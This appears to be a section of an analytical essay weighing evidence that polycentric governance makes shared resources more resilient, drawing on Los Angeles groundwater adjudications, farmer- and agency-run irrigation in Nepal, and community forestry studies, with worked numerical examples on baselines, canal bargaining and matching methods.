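Baldwin and colleagues found in their 2023 review that most studies of polycentric governance cover only short periods. Researchers can rarely observe resilience in two years or less. If a severe drought comes once in twenty years on average, a two-year study has about a one-in-ten chance of including one. For budworm outbreaks, which come about every 45 years, the chance would be smaller.

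Even a study that covers the shock may end too soon. Two years after the sea warms, the cautious regime's stock has fallen from 75 to 70 percent of K, and the other regime's from 25 to 20 percent. The second loss is larger in proportion, but two readings are not enough to tell that the first stock will level off and the second will not. After ten years, the stocks are at 63 and 10 percent.

Researchers don't have to wait for decades in the field, because they can often reconstruct a long series from well records, catch reports, satellite images or court files. A good comparison would have four features:

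- *A common shock.* Both regimes should face the same drought or price crash at about the same strength, or the difference in results may only reflect an easier test.
- *A baseline.* Researchers need to know the condition and trend of the resource before the shock.
- *A long series.* The data should run well past the resource's expected return time and record when each regime changed its rules.
- *A comparison regime.* Without a similar resource under centralized control, a good recovery might be due to rain.

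The choice of baseline can change which regime looks more resilient. Suppose that during a five-year drought the water table falls by 4 meters in a polycentric basin and by 9 meters in a centralized one. The polycentric basin did better if each is compared with its water level just before the drought. But suppose its water table had been rising by half a meter a year, the centralized basin's had been falling by a meter a year, and both trends would have continued without the drought. Then the drought lowered the water table by 6.5 meters in the polycentric basin and by only 4 in the centralized one. By this measure the centralized basin withstood the drought better, though it still has a serious problem because it was already losing water.

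A single drought also tests a regime against only one kind of shock. A regime that survives a drought might still fail when crop prices collapse or a new city starts to buy water, so researchers should compare responses to several kinds of shock wherever they have the records to do so.

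## Groundwater in Los Angeles: the first case

The oldest support for premise 3, that polycentric regimes did better than centralized ones, comes from a group of groundwater basins in and around Los Angeles. Elinor Ostrom studied one of them, West Basin, for her doctorate in the early 1960s. Her student William Blomquist later compared eight basins in *Dividing the Waters* (1992), using minutes, reports and interviews to reconstruct how people there came to govern their water.

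Several of these basins meet the criteria for polycentric governance more clearly than most cases in the literature. In West Basin, a court, a state department, a county department, two water districts and an association of pumpers each ran part of the system, and they had to take account of one another.

### Raymond Basin goes to court

Raymond Basin is a small aquifer that supplies Pasadena and its neighbors. Between 1922 and 1937, the water level in Pasadena's wells fell by more than 100 feet. Nobody knew the basin's safe yield, the amount that pumpers could take each year without depleting it. Pumpers did not learn until the early 1940s that they had exceeded it every year since 1913, by about a third on average.

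Pasadena had already helped found the Metropolitan Water District, a wholesaler that would bring water from the Colorado River. To end the overdraft alone, the city would have had to halve its pumping and buy this more expensive water while the others pumped as before. It asked the other pumpers to cut back too, and when they did not agree, it sued them in September 1937.

The judge, Frank Collier, turned the suit into an adjudication, a court process that fixes how much each party may pump. It covered everyone who took more than 100 acre-feet a year. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep, or to supply five people for a year. Collier asked state engineers to investigate, and the parties shared the bill of about $53,000, so they argued from one set of facts instead of hiring rival experts. In 1941 the engineers reported that the basin's safe yield was 21,900 acre-feet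 a year, while withdrawals and claimed rights came to 29,400.

The lawsuit had also changed what would happen if talks failed. Before it, everyone would have kept pumping. Now a judge would divide the water, nobody could predict how, and several parties could have won or lost everything. California law gave landowners above a basin the first claim to its water and let others, such as cities, take only the surplus, in order of seniority. An overdrawn basin has no surplus, so a strict reading could have left the cities with nothing. But a person who takes water openly for five years against the owner's interest can also acquire a right to it, and the cities might have done so.

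Most of them preferred to settle, and it helped that one lawyer represented sixteen of the parties. Their agreement rested on a new idea called "mutual prescription". Under this idea, because the basin was overdrawn, each pumper had been infringing on all the others for years, so they had all acquired rights of equal rank and should take the same proportional cut. Each party's right was based on the most it had pumped steadily for five years before the suit, then reduced by about a third. Collier adopted the plan, which took effect in the 1945 water year.

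Only one company had refused to sign, and it appealed. It argued that it had never run short, so nobody had infringed on its right. An appeals court agreed, but in 1949 the California Supreme Court restored the judgment, reasoning that courts would act too late if owners could not sue until their wells failed.

Rainfall in Los Angeles was below normal in sixteen of the next twenty years, which severely tested the new regime. Water levels in Raymond Basin nevertheless rose until 1950 and held steady until 1955. The engineers then raised their estimate of the safe yield, the court raised the limit to match, and levels fell somewhat before settling. Pumpers kept to their limits so well that nobody had to impose a penalty in more than 45 years.

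This is better evidence of resilience than many studies offer, because it includes a shock, a baseline and many years of data. But Pasadena also had Colorado River water from 1941, and the other pumpers bought more and more of it. The Monk Hill part of the basin had no connection to this supply, and the pumping limit left it badly short. Pasadena pumped less than its share and sold the difference to Monk Hill's water companies, which also exceeded their limits without penalty until their own connection opened in 1955. Raymond Basin withstood the drought with a cap on pumping, some flexibility and a second source of water, and its record alone is not enough to separate their effects.

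### West and Central Basins against the sea

West Basin lies along the coast, and nearly all its fresh water arrives underground from Central Basin, its inland neighbor. By the early 1950s, pumpers were taking about 90,000 acre-feet a year, while about 25,000 flowed in. The water table had fallen below sea level, and seawater was seeping in. Between 1950 and 1956, the salt water moved inland about 1,100 feet a year.

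In 1946, pumpers formed an association to study the problem. It set dues and votes in proportion to the pumping each member declared, so a member that understated its pumping lost votes and one that overstated it paid more. Members wanted another source of water before they cut back, so they needed to create a public district that could join the Metropolitan Water District. Inland voters, whose wells were still fresh, defeated the first proposal in January 1947. Supporters redrew the boundaries to leave out most of the inland cities and won by eight to one that November. The inland cities had joined by the end of 1953.

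Three pumpers had meanwhile started a Raymond-style lawsuit, which grew to about 500 parties. In 1952 the state's engineers recommended cutting pumping by two-thirds. This alarmed the larger producers, who drafted an agreement to cut it by 25 percent instead. The agreement would bind its signers only if parties holding 70 percent of the rights signed, so nobody risked cutting back alone. It took effect in 1955, and within about a year water levels rose by 5 to 15 feet in the southern parts of the basin. The final judgment, in 1961, set total rights at about 64,000 acre-feet, roughly double most estimates of the safe yield.

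The judgment could allow so much because the pumpers were also adding water. When West Basin cut back, its water table rose, and less water flowed in from Central Basin, where pumping was still growing. By 1958 the flow had reversed in some places. The two basins' associations persuaded the state legislature to authorize a new kind of district, and in 1959 voters created one that covers both. It taxes each acre-foot pumped and pays for imported water, which the county sinks into the ground upstream. The district then went to court on behalf of Central Basin's users, and a 1965 judgment limited pumping there too. Another judgment that year guaranteed the two basins a minimum flow from the San Gabriel Valley upstream.

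To hold back seawater, engineers tried injecting fresh water into an abandoned well. Water levels rose in nearby wells, and the state then paid for a mile-long trial. By the early 1990s, 185 injection wells protected West Basin's coastline. Blomquist (1994) explains in *The Local Groundwater Economy in Los Angeles County, California* that this ridge of fresh water also lets pumpers keep the water table low farther inland, which draws in more water from Central Basin. He calls the district, which had a staff of three, a provider that contracts with specialists.

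The arrangements restored the flow of fresh water, but members took so long to agree on them that they lost part of the basin to seawater. West Basin's lawsuit lasted sixteen years, and paused when the judge found that he owned stock in one of the parties. By 1957, pumpers had removed over 800,000 acre-feet more water than had flowed in, and seawater had replaced at least half of that deficit. The injection wells trapped about 600,000 acre-feet of salt water on their inland side, about a fifth of the basin's usable storage, and it was still moving inland when Blomquist wrote.

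### Seven basins on seven criteria

Ostrom's dissertation, *Public Entrepreneurship* (1965), concluded that West Basin's pumpers had achieved their physical aims and reached working agreements, but with a "non-optimum program" in economic terms. The rules gave pumpers too little reason to consider the costs they imposed on others.

Blomquist's later verdict, in *The Evolution and Performance of Groundwater Management Institutions in Southern California* (1992), was more favorable. He assessed the seven basins that had a working program and rated performance high on all seven of his criteria, with some differences in efficiency and equity. The criteria were compliance, effectiveness, the cost of management, efficient use of the resource, whether those who benefit pay, whether pumping rights are fairly shared, and adaptability.

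Users complied remarkably well even though no basin had ever penalized one. Blomquist argues that they did so because they had written the rules themselves and everyone's pumping was public. In 1970, Central Basin's watermaster, the official who monitors a judgment, named two companies or owners in the annual report for repeatedly filing late. The problem did not appear in the next report.

The programs also ended the depletion. By 1985, users in the seven basins consumed close to 2.45 million acre-feet of water a year, only about 1.03 million of it groundwater. In all but one of the basins with pumping limits, imported water had arrived at least a decade before the limits, yet pumping had kept rising. This is Blomquist's best evidence that imports alone did not end the depletion.

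Management costs varied widely. The table gives them per acre-foot of groundwater pumped in 1985, with a five-year average for Main San Gabriel. The costs include replenishment water where a basin buys it.

| Basin | Limit on pumping | Barrier against seawater | Management cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond | Fixed | No | $3.50 |
| Chino | Reset each year | No | $15.00 |
| San Fernando | Reset each year | No | $15.23 |
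| Main San Gabriel | Reset each year | No | $15.47 |
| Central | Fixed | Yes | $73.77 |
| West | Fixed | Yes | $77.40 |
| Orange County | None | Yes | $151.79 |

To judge whether this money was well spent, Blomquist estimated what water would have cost if the pumpers had ruined the basins. Everyone would have needed imported water, at $240 an acre-foot, and reservoirs to replace the natural storage underground. He put the total at about $740 an acre-foot, compared with averages of $154 to $268 with the basins intact.

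Most of the saving comes from the reservoirs, which account for about $500 of the $740. Without them, the case for some basins is much weaker. Pumping an acre-foot cost about $134. With management included, groundwater cost $211 in West Basin, slightly less than imported water, and $286 in Orange County, which was more than imported water. Blomquist used the lowest estimate of storage costs he could find, so his conclusion is probably safe. But he compared managed basins with ruined ones, which gives good evidence for managing groundwater and little evidence on whether many authorities manage it better than one.

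### Orange County: one district and no limits

Of the seven, Orange County comes closest to a centralized regime. A single water district, founded in 1933, runs the basin, and its users have never divided up the right to pump. Landowners pump as much as they want and pay a tax on each acre-foot. The district uses this money and property taxes to buy imported water and sink it into the ground. West and Central Basins copied Orange County's pumping tax.

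Like the other regimes, the district halted depletion. It was better prepared for drought in one respect, because its seawater barrier used purified wastewater, whereas West and Central Basins were still injecting imported drinking water. The district also kept more of its small pumpers.

However, its management cost was about twice that of West and Central Basins, the fairest comparison because they also border the sea. With no limit on pumping, the district had to buy more water to replace what people took, and it built and staffed its own facilities instead of contracting with other agencies. Property owners also subsidized the pumpers, who paid about $166 an acre-foot for water whose full cost was $286. Blomquist worried that a longer drought would put the basin at risk, since people could keep pumping while replacement water became scarce.

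Orange County differs from its neighbors both in having a single manager and in not limiting pumping. A single district that did set limits might have avoided much of the extra cost. The comparison is also between one local agency and several, all under the same state laws. Orange County bought water from the same wholesaler as the others, and won a guaranteed flow from the Santa Ana River by suing its upstream neighbors. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about what a state ministry in charge of every basin would have achieved.

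### The failure on the Mojave

On the other side of the mountains, the Mojave Water Agency tried to copy the formula. The state was building an aqueduct that would reach the area in about 1972, and in 1964 the agency hired James Krieger, a well-known water lawyer, to prepare a division of pumping rights. Krieger had criticized the Raymond judgment in 1955, partly for the uncertainty it created for pumpers. Because the judgment based rights on past use, it gave people elsewhere a reason to pump more before anyone sued.

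The agency's board called the overdraft an "unquestionable fact." In the same year, the state's Department of Water Resources published a bulletin that described each part of the river system and found no apparent overdraft. Lawyers also disagreed about whether the water was a series of basins or an underground stream, which fall under different laws. The agency invited the big pumpers to its first presentation by letter and everyone else by public notice. Small farmers downstream concluded that large upstream users were dividing the water among themselves.

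The agency sued in 1966. Early in 1969, floods raised some wells by as much as 40 feet, and the problem seemed less urgent. A former state senator joined the board that year to stop the suit. To win support, the negotiators offered generous rights to parties who would sign. Their agreement needed signatures covering 150,000 acre-feet of rights, although the most optimistic estimates put the yearly supply at 75,000, or perhaps 100,000 counting water that seeped back after use. They had also left out two military bases that pumped heavily. The effort collapsed after ten years, leaving the pumpers on bad terms.

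Blomquist blamed haste and the attempt to impose a formula before people agreed they had a problem. A supporter of polycentric governance could add that one agency was trying to do too much. The agency brought the suit, hired the experts and would have policed the result. In Raymond Basin, by contrast, Pasadena had sued, but state engineers had established the facts.

A critic can reply that the Mojave had the same state laws and courts as the successful basins, and some of the same lawyers and scientists, so these conditions allow users to cooperate but don't ensure that they will. The Mojave also had enough independent bodies to block the plan. Both readings fit the facts. The scores on the seven criteria exclude the Mojave because it had no program to rate, so they describe how well regimes performed once they existed.

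### Outside help and missing voices

The pumpers designed most of their institutions, but they relied on the courts and the state government for things they could not have supplied themselves. The courts could bind people who refused to join. The legislature protected pumpers from losing their rights when they switched to imported water, and it authorized the new districts. The state also paid half the cost of monitoring Raymond Basin for almost four decades.

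Imported water mattered most. Users in West Basin imported about 18,000 acre-feet in 1933 and 276,000 in 1990, when groundwater was about 15 percent of what they used. The imports came from the Colorado River and later from northern California, and the seven criteria don't cover how those places fared. Basins with the same institutions but no water to import would face much harder choices.

Defenders of the case can fairly argue that outside help from the courts and the legislature is part of polycentric governance. But cheap imported water is a resource that a centralized regime could also have used.

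Many small users stopped pumping, some of them rather than pay lawyers to defend a right to a few acre-feet. A second suit in West Basin named 120 producers, mostly small, and by 1963 only twelve of them were still pumping. Blomquist acknowledged that the big users could have exempted the small ones with almost no harm to the basin, as two later judgments did. But suburbs were also replacing farms. In Orange County, which had no adjudication, the number of users pumping 25 acre-feet a year or less still fell from 780 in 1970 to 250 in 1985. Those who left received nothing, whereas pumpers with court-defined rights in the four basins along the San Gabriel River could sell those rights.

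The judgments divided water among the people who pumped it and left out everything else that depends on it. An earlier review of California's adjudicated basins, led by Langridge and cited in *Comparative Analysis of Institutions to Govern the Groundwater Commons in California* (Langridge and Ansell, 2018), found that judgments seldom address environmental uses or the overdraft that built up before them. Contamination was also found in the Main San Gabriel, Chino and San Fernando basins, mostly from land uses that predated the programs. Blomquist argued that the programs reduced the harm because users had other water to turn to, but that they had not been designed to prevent contamination.

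The people who assessed these basins also had a stake in the result. Ostrom encouraged Blomquist to choose the topic, ran part of the research project with him and wrote the foreword to his book, whose publisher existed to promote self-government. Both were testing ideas they had helped to develop. *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma* (Blomquist and Ostrom, 1985), for example, used West Basin to examine five conditions for cooperation. This is a reason for caution about their summary judgments, but less so about the underlying record, which rests largely on court files and published accounts. Much of the evidence against the theory also comes from them.

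### Storage, drought and later research

The old judgments were easier to change than critics of "paper rights" might have expected. In 1974, Raymond Basin's parties began letting anyone who sank water into the ground pump up to 80 percent of it back out the following year. In 1984, after similar boards had appeared in neighboring basins, they replaced the state as watermaster with a ten-member board of users' representatives. West Basin changed its rules the same year so that companies could pump out polluted water, clean it and return it without using up their rights.

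Legal doctrine also changed. In 1975 the California Supreme Court overturned a judgment that applied mutual prescription in the San Fernando Valley, and Chino's pumpers had to design a different way to divide rights.

Drought strained the weakest part of the system, its reliance on imported water. The wholesaler gave replenishment water a lower priority in shortages, and the price of that water rose from about $13 an acre-foot in 1961 to $153 by the late 1980s. The district serving West and Central Basins turned to treated wastewater, which cost less than $10, and by 1990 it had reduced its pumping tax. In Raymond Basin, Sierra Madre had no physical access to imported water, so it had to pump beyond its limit.

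Storage problems were harder to fix. Preserving the basins was worth the cost mainly because they could hold water in reserve for dry years. But the judgments in Raymond, West and Central Basins set the same pumping limit every year, so pumpers gained little by leaving water underground in wet years. Blomquist counted the failure to define storage rights among the programs' biggest shortcomings. The three later judgments reset the limit each year and let some users store water.

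Later researchers reached less uniform conclusions. According to Langridge and Ansell's survey of this work, Steed (2011) found that four adjudicated basins under Los Angeles County varied in how well they responded to change. Porse and colleagues (2015) judged the Los Angeles arrangements adaptive, but added that access to water from elsewhere had made adapting easier.

Langridge and Ansell compared two basins on California's central coast that had similar land use and populations, and where local institutions had formed well before the state's 2014 groundwater law. Santa Paula went through adjudication, while the legislature gave Pajaro Valley a special district, much like Orange County's. Santa Paula's users had clearer rights, but its managers dealt less with other agencies, which left them fewer strategies. A court can therefore strengthen users' rights while weakening mutual adjustment.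 Pajaro Valley's district had a broader mission and worked with more partners, yet its water levels were still falling. Neither arrangement fully solved the problem.

There are few comparisons with state-run groundwater, the evidence premise 3 most depends on. Langridge and Ansell mention two, both from 2015. Endo compared Orange County with a nationally subsidized system around Tokyo and found advantages and disadvantages in each. Skurray found better compliance in Central Basin than in Western Australia's state-regulated Gnangara Basin. That favors the Los Angeles model, but Central Basin's pumpers could buy imported water once they reached their limits, which made the limits much easier to obey.

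## Irrigation in Nepal: farmer-run and agency-run systems

In Nepal, both farmers and government agencies run irrigation systems, which allows a comparison that the Los Angeles basins don't. Nepali farmers have dug and run their own canals for centuries. *From Design Principles to Principles of Design* (Ratajczyk 2018) cites an estimate of 100,000 such systems. Since 1950, the government has also built and run canals, often with steel gates and concrete.

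Elinor Ostrom and two colleagues went to Nepal to evaluate the government's decentralization program for the US aid agency, but found it so centralized that criticizing it seemed useless. Farmers already ran many canals without the government, so the team proposed comparing those canals with the government's. Ostrom told this story in a keynote speech, *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital to Outperform Agency Managed Systems*. She recalled preparing to study why the farmers' systems "seem to be so much more effective," so the team had a result in mind before it had much data.

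### The database and its results

The Nepal Irrigation Institutions and Systems database began with 135 case studies, many of them by Prachanda Pradhan and Robert Yoder, two specialists in farmer-run irrigation. Researchers read each case study and filled in a standard form, but the studies had been written for other purposes and often lacked information the form required.

John Ambler of the Ford Foundation supported a return to the field to fill the gaps. He also worried that readers would attribute the farmers' better results to their small canals, so the team added larger farmer systems and smaller agency systems to compare more medium-sized canals of both kinds. It visited 80 systems and found that its earlier coding had been quite accurate and that the contrast between the two types had become stronger. *Farmer and Government Organized Irrigation Systems in Nepal* (Shivakoti and Ostrom,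 1993), an early analysis, covered 127 systems. By 2000 the total was 231, with 183 run by farmers and 48 by agencies.

Ostrom reported three measures of performance. Physical condition is how well people had maintained a system, given its type of canal and headworks (the structure that diverts water from the river into the canal). Technical efficiency is the share of the water entering the canal that reaches its far end. Cropping intensity is the number of crops the land carries in a year. Farmer-run systems generally did better on all three. Because cropping intensity counts harvests, it doesn't show whether each harvest was also larger.

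The widest reported gap was in water delivery to farmers at the far end, or tail, of the canal. About 53 percent of the farmer systems delivered adequate and predictable water there, compared with 11 percent of the agency systems. If the researchers had this information for every canal, those shares amount to about 97 farmer systems and 5 agency systems. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, even with only 48 agency systems. The selection of canals is a bigger concern, because the database started from canals that scholars had found interesting enough to write about, and its 183 farmer systems are fewer than one in 500 of those in the country.

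### Why concrete can hurt the tail end

Farmers near the top of a canal, the head end, can take water first, and they have little reason to leave much for farmers at the tail unless they need something from them. In Nepal, they often need labor. Traditional headworks are made of mud and wood, and farmers have to repair or rebuild them frequently. Head-end farmers usually can't supply enough labor alone, so tail-end farmers can ask for water in return for their work. Farmers assign the work and settle the shares of water at the same annual meeting.

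Permanent headworks remove most of this work, and with it the tail-enders' bargaining power. Ostrom's team found that systems without permanent headworks outperformed those with modern ones of cement and steel, but that fully lined canals did well. Lining stops water from leaking out, so it helps the tail-enders without reducing the head-enders' need for their labor.

To see how much can depend on this, suppose two equal groups of farmers share a canal, one with fields at the head and the other with fields at the tail. In the dry season, the canal carries 120 units of water. A group that uses X units gains 20X − X²/10 dollars in crops, so each extra unit is worth less than the last, and units beyond 100 are worth nothing. Rebuilding the headworks takes 200 days of work a year at $2 a day, and neither group can spare more than 120 days, so they need each other. The obvious bargain is to split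 both work and water evenly.

Then a donor pays for concrete headworks that need no rebuilding. The head-enders take 100 units and leave 20.

| Arrangement | Water, head / tail | Value of all crops | Cost of labor | Head end's net gain | Tail end's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary headworks, even split | 60 / 60 | $1,680 | $400 | $640 | $640 |
| Permanent headworks, head end takes first | 100 / 20 | $1,360 | $0 | $1,000 | $360 |
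| Permanent headworks, even split | 60 / 60 | $1,680 | $0 | $840 | $840 |

The concrete headworks cut the value of the crops by about a fifth and nearly halve the tail-enders' gain. But the two groups together end up slightly better off, with $1,360 instead of $1,280, because nobody has to rebuild the headworks. If a day's work were worth less than $1.60, they would be better off in total with the old headworks. Ostrom's three measures cover canals, water and crops, but not the days people spend on upkeep. A canal with permanent headworks can therefore score worse on efficiency and cropping even though its farmers gain overall. This weakens the case against concrete on grounds of total welfare, though not on grounds of fairness.

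The best arrangement in the example is permanent headworks with an agreed split. The head-enders would lose $160 and so would not volunteer for it, but the tail-enders would gain $480 and could compensate them. Ostrom pointed to something similar in practice. In Nepal, water fees were not uniformly collected or spent on the canal they came from, so nobody needed the tail-enders' contributions. Where fees do pay for a canal's upkeep, tail-enders might recover some of the influence their labor used to give them.

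Ostrom thought the harm from concrete headworks was avoidable. She blamed governments and donors who built them without finding out who already held rights to the water, and who assumed that farmers would work out how to share it. Lam (1996) added in *Improving the performance of small-scale irrigation systems* that, over the longer term, technical investments can widen the differences in interests and resources among irrigators, which often weakens their incentive to help with maintenance. Farmers on agency-run systems also have little incentive to take part in management.

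### Size, site and age

Some of the gap could come from where agencies build, because farmers probably dug canals on the easiest streams first and left the harder sites to engineers. Ostrom said the farmers' advantage remained after her team controlled for size, slope and other relevant physical characteristics, which answers much of this objection.

She doesn't list the age of the systems among her controls. Farmer canals that never worked may have disappeared long before any researcher arrived, while the government's failures are recent enough to study. This can't be the whole explanation, because many of the farmers' canals are young too. Most of the 19 systems that researchers have followed in the Indrawati valley since the 1980s date from the 1960s and 1970s.

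The finding about headworks has a similar weakness. Engineers may have built permanent headworks on the rivers that most often wash temporary ones away, or on canals that were already in trouble. Either would make permanent headworks look harmful even if they weren't. Nobody assigned canals or headworks at random, so statistical controls can reduce these doubts but not remove them.

By Ostrom's account, many of the agencies built canals without settling the rules for distributing the water. The comparison is therefore partly between canals with working rules and canals with none. This makes it strong evidence against building canals and ignoring the people who use them, but weaker evidence against an agency that sets a water schedule and hires guards to enforce it.

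### Nineteen systems over three decades

Following the same canals over time removes some of these problems, because a canal's slope and river change little. Few studies of shared resources do this. In *Analyzing the dynamic complexity of development interventions*, Lam and Ostrom (2010) examined a project that assisted the 19 Indrawati systems in the mid-1980s. They noted that the usual approach in Asia, hiring outside engineers to replace what farmers had built, had rarely led to long-term improvement.

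The Water and Energy Commission Secretariat, a government body, ran the project with the International Irrigation Management Institute and money from the Ford Foundation. Project staff listed 119 canals in the area, looked more closely at those at least two kilometers long, and found 23 with room to expand. Farmers from 19 of these agreed to take part and accept new members, and they ranked the repairs they wanted. Each system received a fixed sum, and whatever the farmers saved on the most urgent work paid for the next items on their list. In return, they had to elect a management committee, visit well-run farmer systems for training, and write their own rules.

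Two senior engineers could approve a design change on the spot if most of the users asked for it. Ratajczyk reports from the project's records that 41 percent of the 150 most urgent structures were redesigned at the farmers' request during construction. The savings paid for another 140 structures and activities, and the irrigated area grew by more than half. However, wages sometimes arrived more than six weeks late, and some committee members never turned up.

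After one monsoon season, the project team surveyed the 19 systems and judged all of them more organized and more productive than before. But only one system reported following all the rules it had made. Eight others said their rules were in operation, and the other ten had nothing to report. Sixteen associations still held meetings, mostly to organize maintenance.

The database has later observations from 1991 and 1999. Ostrom, Lam, Pradhan and Shivakoti conclude in *Improving Irrigation in Asia*, their book on the 19 systems, that farmers can build on such a project, but that lasting gains require them to keep acting together and to support local leaders who prompt others to adjust. One round of construction could improve the canals, but the cooperation that kept them working needed renewing, and the government never paid for that. Some systems later received money for canal repairs from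 village committees, the national irrigation department or the United Nations, but nobody repeated the training, although the project team had considered better management the project's most valuable result.

This explanation is plausible, but the causation could also run the other way, since farmers have more reason to attend meetings about a canal that still brings water. A study of assisted systems alone can't separate the project's effects from changes that reached the whole valley, such as better seeds or new markets. Ratajczyk also found that only 29 of the database's more than 500 variables had complete records for all 19 systems in all three rounds.

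### Are the farmers' canals polycentric?

Most of this evidence concerns community management. Argali Raj Kulo, a canal about 300 years old in southern Nepal, waters 48 hectares for some 155 households. *Argali Raj Kulo (Jethi Kulo) Irrigation System, Argali Village Panchayat, Southern Nepal* (2025) describes how membership depends on owning land there. The canal is a good example of self-government, but it has a single center of decision-making because one body of users makes its rules.

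A stream that feeds several canals comes closer to the definition of polycentric governance. Each of the 19 assisted systems shares its source with at least two others, and two of them, Dhap Kulo and Subedar Ko Kulo, also serve overlapping land. The farmers of one system built their canal to catch water that leaked from another. These groups of farmers are independent but affect one another's water. For polycentric governance, it also matters whether they adjust to one another under shared rules, but the database treats each canal as a separate case, so its main comparison provides little evidence about how well several authorities manage one stream.

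The assistance project was polycentric in some respects while it lasted, because farmers' associations, a government body and outside funders each made some decisions. But the government body set the terms and then left, so the project is better evidence for co-management than for a lasting system of many authorities.

### Earthquakes, migration and federal government

The comparison of farmer and agency systems measured performance in ordinary years, so it doesn't directly measure resilience. The earthquakes of April and May 2015 were a much harder test. When Ratajczyk and a local team visited 17 of the 19 Indrawati systems late in 2016, the canals were working at 60 percent or less of their pre-earthquake productivity, and farmers were still struggling to find equipment and materials. Landslides and washed-out roads had cut off the other two systems, so the team may have missed some of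 the worst damage.

These farmers cope with floods nearly every year, usually with little outside help, because they know the work and can do it by hand. Earthquakes of this size come perhaps once in a century, and repairs can require machinery that no village owns. The earthquakes also damaged most of the district's canals at once, so aid to one left less for the others. Self-government made these canals resilient to familiar shocks, but after the earthquakes they depended on larger authorities, as Ostrom's eighth principle would suggest. The visits didn't cover agency systems, so they aren't evidence of which type recovered better.

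The decade-long Maoist conflict was another kind of shock, and people blamed it for the failure of one of the 19 systems. Emigration is a slower pressure, which the Indrawati farmers reported as a fairly common problem with small effects so far. If the headworks mechanism is right, it could eventually do more damage. When tail-end families leave, the remaining farmers may have too few workers to rebuild the headworks, and as wages rise, concrete headworks become more attractive. But the workers who stay are also harder to replace, which could strengthen their claim to water. *Institutional Change of Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems* (2024) describes how several pressures on Nepali agriculture have changed the rules, norms and procedures that farmers use to run their canals.

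Nepal's 2015 constitution created a federation and gave federal, provincial and local governments each some responsibility for irrigation. This formally moves Nepal toward polycentric governance, since a farmers' association can turn to several authorities for help after a landslide. But each authority also has a reason to wait for another to send equipment.

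## Forests: community, local and state control

Forests are easier to compare than irrigation systems, which researchers have to visit canal by canal, because satellite images show where tree cover has disappeared since 2000. There are also many cases to compare, since many governments have handed forests to the people who live beside them. Communities have the main responsibility for about 13 percent of the world's forests, according to the University of Manchester's *Community forest management simultaneously reduces poverty and deforestation in Nepal*. *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) cites 28 percent for Africa, Asia and Latin America, counting forests that governments have officially designated for management by local communities and Indigenous peoples.

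Very little of the evidence on these handovers compares one authority with several overlapping ones.

### Forests that users watch

In 1992 Ostrom and her colleagues started the International Forestry Resources and Institutions program so that researchers in different countries would study forests in the same way. Local teams measure trees in sample plots and interview the people who use the forest.

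In *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (2005), Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom used the program's data on 178 groups of forest users. Foresters reported better forest conditions where groups monitored more regularly, whether or not the group was formally organized, depended heavily on the forest or had strong social ties. In *Forest Commons and Local Enforcement* (2008), Ashwini Chhatre and Arun Agrawal examined 152 forests in nine countries and found that forests were more likely to regrow where local enforcement was stronger.

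Official protection seemed to matter less. *Parks, People, and Forest Protection* (Hayes 2006) compared 76 legally protected government forests with 87 public, private and communal forests that people used for other purposes. Foresters' ratings of vegetation density did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is a poor result for parks, but it doesn't favor communal ownership either.

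These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since villagers have more reason to patrol a healthy forest than a bare hillside.

*A Global Analysis of the Social and Environmental Outcomes of Community Forests* (Hajjar et al., 2021) covers 643 cases in 51 countries. Most reportedly brought gains for the environment and for incomes. But people's access to the forest and their rights over it often got worse when governments formalized community management, and few cases had good results for the environment, incomes and rights together. The share of successes could be too high, because researchers and donors may be more likely to write about projects they had high hopes for. That bias can't easily explain the loss of rights, which hopeful observers would be less inclined to report.

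### How to count trees that nobody cut

To measure how many trees a policy saved, researchers have to estimate how many would have disappeared without it. They base the estimate on similar places that did not have the policy.

Suppose a country has 200 subdistricts with equal areas of forest, and half of them have community forests. The government preferred to hand over remote hillsides to communities and keep the timber near roads. The table shows the average forest loss in each kind of subdistrict over ten years, with the number of subdistricts in brackets.

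| Location | With community forests | Without community forests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 8 hectares (80) | 10 hectares (20) | 2 hectares |
| Near a road | 40 hectares (20) | 60 hectares (80) | 20 hectares |
| All | 14.4 hectares (100) | 50 hectares (100) | 35.6 hectares |

Most of the difference of 35.6 hectares per subdistrict in the bottom row comes from the roads rather than from community forests. Matching pairs each subdistrict that has community forests with a similar one that doesn't, so remote places are compared only with remote places. The average saving is then (80 × 2 + 20 × 20) / 100, or 5.6 hectares.

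Matching can only use recorded characteristics, and villagers who asked for a community forest may already have cared more about trees. Records from before the handover can help correct for this. If the subdistricts that later got community forests were already losing 2 hectares fewer per decade than their matches, researchers subtract those 2 hectares and credit the policy with the remaining 3.6. This assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the policy.

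Neither step corrects for displacement. Suppose villagers cut one hectare less in their own forest and one hectare more in a neighbor's. If the neighbor's forest is also the one theirs is matched with, the comparison shows two hectares saved, although the country has lost as much forest as it would have otherwise.

### Nepal and its neighbors

Oldekop, Sims and colleagues (2019), in *Reductions in deforestation and poverty from decentralized forest management in Nepal*, used near-complete information on the country's more than 18,000 community forests. They compared subdistricts with and without such forests that had started from similar social and physical conditions, taking forest data from satellite images and poverty data from the national census. They estimated that between 2000 and 2012 community forestry reduced deforestation by 37 percent and poverty by 4.3 percent, compared with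 what would have happened without it.

The absolute amounts are small. The University of Manchester reports that community forestry avoided 1.7 hectares of deforestation and lifted 14 households out of poverty in an average area. Together with the 37 percent reduction, this implies that such an area lost about 2.9 hectares in twelve years instead of about 4.6. But satellite images mainly detect clearings and can miss the gradual thinning that happens when people collect firewood and fodder, which are among the main things Nepali villagers take from forests.

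Larger and older community forests had stronger effects on deforestation, while those in poorer areas had weaker ones. The effect of age could mean that villages get better at managing forests over time, or that the keenest villages applied first. Nepal's main community forestry law dates from 1993, so for many forests the satellite record starts after the handover and can't be used to check whether those villages were already losing fewer trees.

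Economic Development & Institutions' *Community Forestry Management Mechanisms behind a success story in Nepal* (2021) describes the evidence from economists as more mixed. Bluffstone and colleagues (2018) also used matching, but they compared formal user groups with villagers who managed forests informally, and found that the formal groups' forests stored no more carbon. Both findings could be right, because the comparison groups differ. Perhaps forests do better when villagers look after them, whether or not an official has registered the group. This would support community management but make formal government recognition, part of Ostrom's seventh principle, look less important. Still, a government that leaves informal groups alone already gives them some recognition.

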